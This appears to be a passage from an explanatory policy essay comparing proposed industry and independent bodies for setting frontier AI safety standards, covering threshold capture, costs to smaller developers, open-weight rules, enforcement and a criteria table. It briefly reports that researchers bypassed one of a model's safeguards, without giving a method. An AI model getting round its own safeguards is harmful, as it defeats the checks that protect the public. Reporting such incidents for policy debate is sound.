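An industry body can start quickly. Hassabis wanted his proposed body to be working by the end of 2026, less than six months after he proposed it, and to revise its tests every quarter. European standards usually take years to develop. Robinson told the Los Angeles Times that new generations of models now come weeks apart, so even a quarterly revision might arrive after the model it was meant for.

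Developers would also bring unpublished test results, and their adoption would have an immediate effect because Google, OpenAI and Anthropic make many of the most capable models. A strict biology standard that all three followed from the day it launched would protect more people than an excellent one that took four years to reach a vote.

The argument about political control has become stronger. In June 2026 the US commerce secretary placed two Anthropic models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, under export controls a few days after their launch. Researchers at Amazon had bypassed one of Fable 5's safeguards, though Anthropic said less capable rival models could do the same things. TechCentral reports that Anthropic had to disable both models worldwide overnight and restored access two weeks later, after negotiations that followed no rules or protocol. A published test would have given both sides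 a shared basis for their arguments.

But an industry body would not take this power away from the government, because the same official could impose the same controls on a model that had passed every test. A body free of political control also doesn't answer to voters, who have as much at stake in the threshold as developers do. An industry body's speed is most useful for the parts of a standard that don't decide how much risk is acceptable, such as reporting formats and secure connections for testers.

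### Lenient limits and closed doors

Developers benefit from lenient thresholds and could get them without conspiring. Suppose three companies sponsor a standards body, and their current models raise novices' success rate on a hazardous biology task by 6, 11 and 14 percentage points. All three can agree to a limit of 15. Any limit below 14 would require at least one of them to restrict a product it already sells, and that company could threaten to leave. The agreed limit would therefore depend on the sponsors' most dangerous model rather than on biologists' judgment of the risk.

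The same body could be too strict for other developers. In September, Aidan Gomez, head of the Canadian developer Cohere, accused the leading American companies of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. He has a commercial interest too, but compliance costs support part of his complaint. If testing and auditing a model cost $10 million, a developer with revenue of $50 billion would spend 0.02% of it, and one with revenue of $200 million would spend 5%. Hassabis would exempt less capable models from his process, which would help small companies until they build a model good enough to compete with the leading ones.

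Companies that publish their models' weights worry that they might have to follow rules that three of their competitors wrote. 李 reports that the Standards Authority was not expected to evaluate Meta or many developers of open models in its first round, but that its standards could apply to them later if their models reached the threshold. One likely rule, which Hassabis proposes, would require developers to fix dangerous flaws after release, but they can't do this for weights that people have already downloaded.

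A rule like that could be a sound response to a real danger and still shut out competitors. Checking whether the rule follows from the threat model is therefore more useful than asking whether its sponsors are sincere, which didn't help much with the steel companies and plastic conduit either. The people who make that check should not work for a company on either side. Open-weight developers would also need a right to appeal to someone the sponsors didn't appoint.

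Enforcement is the weakest part of the industry's plans. Stan notes that the reports don't set out the Authority's enforcement powers. Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, says international bodies on banking and money laundering succeeded because non-compliance carried real penalties. Under a voluntary system, he says, the outcome is "only a suggestion, not a standard". This is slightly overstated, because a large customer or an insurer can insist on a voluntary standard. But a developer whose model fails a test will be most tempted to ignore the result when the model is valuable and a rival is about to release something similar.

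In September more than 20 countries and the EU called for binding international oversight of frontier models to replace self-regulation. In November OpenAI and Anthropic signed the "Paris call for AI safety and security", which commits its signatories to developing and following common technical standards but leaves open who would write them. Google had not signed when BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* appeared, so the Authority's three sponsors have not all made the same commitments.

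### The four criteria applied

Hassabis's body, the Standards Authority, and the accounting-style board are still proposals or plans. The entries for SB 813 describe the original bill.

| Body or scheme | Independent experts | Broad scientific input | No deciding role for interested parties | Requirements an outsider can check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier Model Forum | Consulted, but members govern | Some outside experts, for particular reports | No | Few, and none binding |
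| Hassabis's body | On the board; majority uncertain | Not specified beyond technical experts | Depends on the board and the federal overseer | Planned, through published protocols and benchmarks |
| Standards Authority | Unknown | Unknown | Probably not, unless the sponsors give up control | Unknown |
| Accounting-style board | Yes | Depends on appointments | Yes, apart from political pressure | Yes, if the board writes them |
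| White House accord | Auditors whom the companies hire | None required | No | None published beyond deadlines |
| SB 813 | Depends on each licensed organisation | Depends on each licensed organisation | Partly, through the attorney general's licence | Vary between organisations |

The Forum is the easiest to judge because it has existed for more than three years and has published its reports. It fails the criterion on interested parties by design, as any trade association would. This does little harm while readers treat its reports as evidence of what companies do, but it becomes a problem when a regulator adopts one of them as a standard.

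Too little is public about the Standards Authority to judge it on most points. Unnamed sources have described what it would do and who might lead it, but not how many directors it would have, who would appoint them, how they would vote, or which scientific disciplines would be represented. If its advisers all came from AI research, it would lack the virologists and statisticians who can tell whether a biology test is any good.

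The Authority's charter would settle several of these questions. It could let a nominating committee with no company employees choose the directors, and give sponsors no power to remove them. The funding terms matter just as much. If each of the three sponsors paid $100 million a year and could stop at a month's notice, the directors would worry about losing that money whenever they judged a sponsor's model. If each sponsor had to pay five years' contributions in advance, a company that disliked a result would have to wait years before it could punish the directors by withholding money.
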